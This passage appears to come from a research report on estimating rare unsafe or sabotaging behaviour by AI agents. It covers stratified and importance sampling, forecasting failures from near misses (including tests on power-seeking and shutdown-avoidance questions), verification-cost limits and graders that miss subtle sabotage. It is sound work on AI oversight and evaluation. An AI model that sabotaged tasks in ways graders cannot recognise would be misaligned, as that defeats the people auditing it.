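An evaluator who suspects that misbehaviour is concentrated in certain tasks can examine more of those tasks. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve security controls. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would include about 1,000 of them, and if none showed misbehaviour, the upper bound on the rate for that group would be 0.3%, even with a perfect evaluation. If the evaluator instead samples 50,000 security tasks and 50,000 others, the bound for the security tasks drops to 0.006%.

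To get an overall rate from this *stratified* sample, the evaluator weights each group's rate by its share of real use:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_g w_g \hat\theta_g$$

If unsafe behaviour occurs in 5 of the 50,000 security tasks and in none of the other tasks, the rate for security tasks is 1 in 10,000. Security tasks make up 1% of real use, so the overall rate is about 1 in a million. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would probably have contained no unsafe cases.

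When no case turns up in either group, however, stratifying can make the overall bound worse. The highest overall rate that fits the clean results puts all the misbehaviour in the group with the most real use per transcript examined. With *n<sub>g</sub>* transcripts from each group, the bound is

$$\theta \leq 3 \times \max_g \frac{w_g}{n_g}$$

In the example, that group is the ordinary tasks, and the bound is 3 × 0.99/50,000, or about 6 per 100,000. A plain random sample of the same size would have given a bound of 3 per 100,000. The evaluator has learned much more about the security tasks and somewhat less about everything else. This is usually worthwhile if sabotage of security controls would do the most damage, but it doesn't support a lower overall rate without another reason to think ordinary tasks are safe.

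#### Sampling from a worse model

*Importance sampling* changes the model instead of the mix of tasks. The evaluator draws replies from a *proposal*, a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each unsafe reply to undo the change:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(\text{reply}_i)}{P_{\text{proposal}}(\text{reply}_i)}$$

Here *y* is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates its proposals by steering the model towards harmful behaviour. Suppose the original model gives an unsafe reply to a request once in a million attempts and the steered model does so once in ten. Then 1,000 steered replies would contain about 100 unsafe ones, with an average weight of about 1 in 100,000. Adding up those weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of about one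 in a million.

The method can fail badly if the steered model used as the proposal misbehaves differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this *under-coverage*. Suppose half of the original model's unsafe replies contain subtle bugs, but the steered model almost always writes blatant ones. Most runs would then give an estimate of about half the true rate. Occasionally, a run would include a subtle bug with an enormous weight, and its estimate would be far too high. An evaluator who saw only a typical run would have no warning of the problem.

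In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal distribution. As the model writes, they use its internal activity to repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in failure. They report better efficiency and reliability on safety-related tasks. The gain presumably depends on whether the internal signals predict the failure in question.

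*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method for choosing which prompts to try more times after the model has passed a brief test on them. This is a sensible way to look for a first case. But because the method tries some prompts more than others, its results can't give an overall rate unless they are weighted, as human labels must be when people read some transcripts more often than others.

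All these methods still need a human or automated grader to recognise unsafe replies. If the grader misses 60% of the unsafe replies at every weight, the estimated rate will be 60% too low.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A safe reply doesn't show how close the model came to an unsafe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to forecast failures that an evaluation is too small to contain. For each query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has four steps:

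1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed.

In symbols,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \quad \text{so} \quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

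The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in a thousand (10<sup>−3</sup>). The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has 10<sup>−0.75</sup>, or about 18%. Sampling one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no unsafe behaviour.

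Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

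They also varied the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

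Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a researcher can calculate without sampling replies. Sabotage has no standard wording, so an evaluator would have to sample many replies to each query and grade them. A kind of sabotage that the grader can't recognise would appear to have zero probability and would not affect the line.

#### Where the line stops being straight

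Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the forecast's assumptions fail. These are that the line used for the forecast stays straight far beyond the evaluation, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that are riskiest in deployment.

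The second assumption can fail even when the evaluator samples at random. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting method wouldn't help if a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones.

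One test of the forecast used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts. An offensive first word is very different from sabotage, but the size of that error is worrying because the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

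The proposed solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. The median improvement on the toxic prompts was a factor of 3.3. A developer could try this for a behaviour it can already score, but an outside auditor usually can't retrain the model.

An extrapolated forecast is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If it predicts failures, the developer has a reason to look for them before release. A forecast of no failures depends on assumptions that the developer can't fully check with the evaluation data.

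### How the cost grows as errors become rarer

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves limits on auditing models that rarely make mistakes. The theorems concern *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 95%, its calibration error is four percentage points.

Let *ε* be the model's error rate and *m* the number of answers that someone has labelled right or wrong. Wang shows that when the calibration error is about as large as *ε*, no method can reliably detect it until *m* × *ε* reaches roughly 1. With one error in 10,000 answers, that means about 10,000 labelled answers. Estimating the size of the calibration error from a random sample is much harder. To get within *δ* of the truth, the auditor needs roughly

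$$m \approx \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\delta^3}$$

labelled answers, where *L* limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. If *L* is 1 and both *ε* and *δ* are one in 10,000, *m* is about 100 million. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test needs only about *ε*/*δ*², or 10,000. These figures leave out constant factors.

The proof assumes that this gap changes smoothly, and its lower bound leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved. More importantly, the formula with *δ*³ doesn't apply to the rate of unsafe acts, because estimating a single rate is easier than comparing accuracy with confidence at every level. About 16 detected cases are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly 50% either way, so the required sample grows in proportion to 1/*θ*. The detection threshold still applies. With a perfect evaluation, the chance of finding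 at least one unsafe case is 63% when the sample is expected to contain one, and 95% when it is expected to contain three, as in the rule of three.

Wang also proves that, in the worst case, signals from models can't reveal calibration error without any true labels, however many answers a judge model examines. Two situations can produce identical answers and judgements but differ in how many answers are correct. The proof doesn't rule out a grader whose error rates people have measured, since that measurement supplies labels.

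#### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

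They ask what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with a particular form of complete ignorance about that rate, the chance that the program survives a further time *t* is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of it running for a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only if they already had strong reasons to believe the program was that reliable, and in that case the test adds little to the evidence.

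Transcripts can replace hours in the formula, with *n* × *s* in place of *t*₀. With 100,000 clean transcripts and a sensitivity of 40%, the chance of no unsafe case is 50% over the next 40,000 transcripts and about 4% over the next million. This starting point gives no weight to the possibility that the model never misbehaves, so someone with good reason to take that possibility seriously should be more optimistic. A developer also can't assume that the clean record applies to an updated model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence in the repair.

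Computing power has since made long tests much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether to trust the test equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. In an AI evaluation, the grader is the oracle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the grader can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage. Even unlimited transcripts can't raise the audit's sensitivity to that sabotage above 90%, so a reader who initially thought it 10% likely should still think it at least about 1.1% likely after the audit finds no case.

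Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence, and that readers have wrongly credited them with a fixed number. For systems that need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate, their 1993 paper suggests designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on that much reliability. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Someone deploying an AI agent can plan in the same way. If the bound is 14 unsafe tasks per 100,000 and the agent does a million tasks a month, the other safeguards should be able to cope with about 140 unsafe tasks a month.
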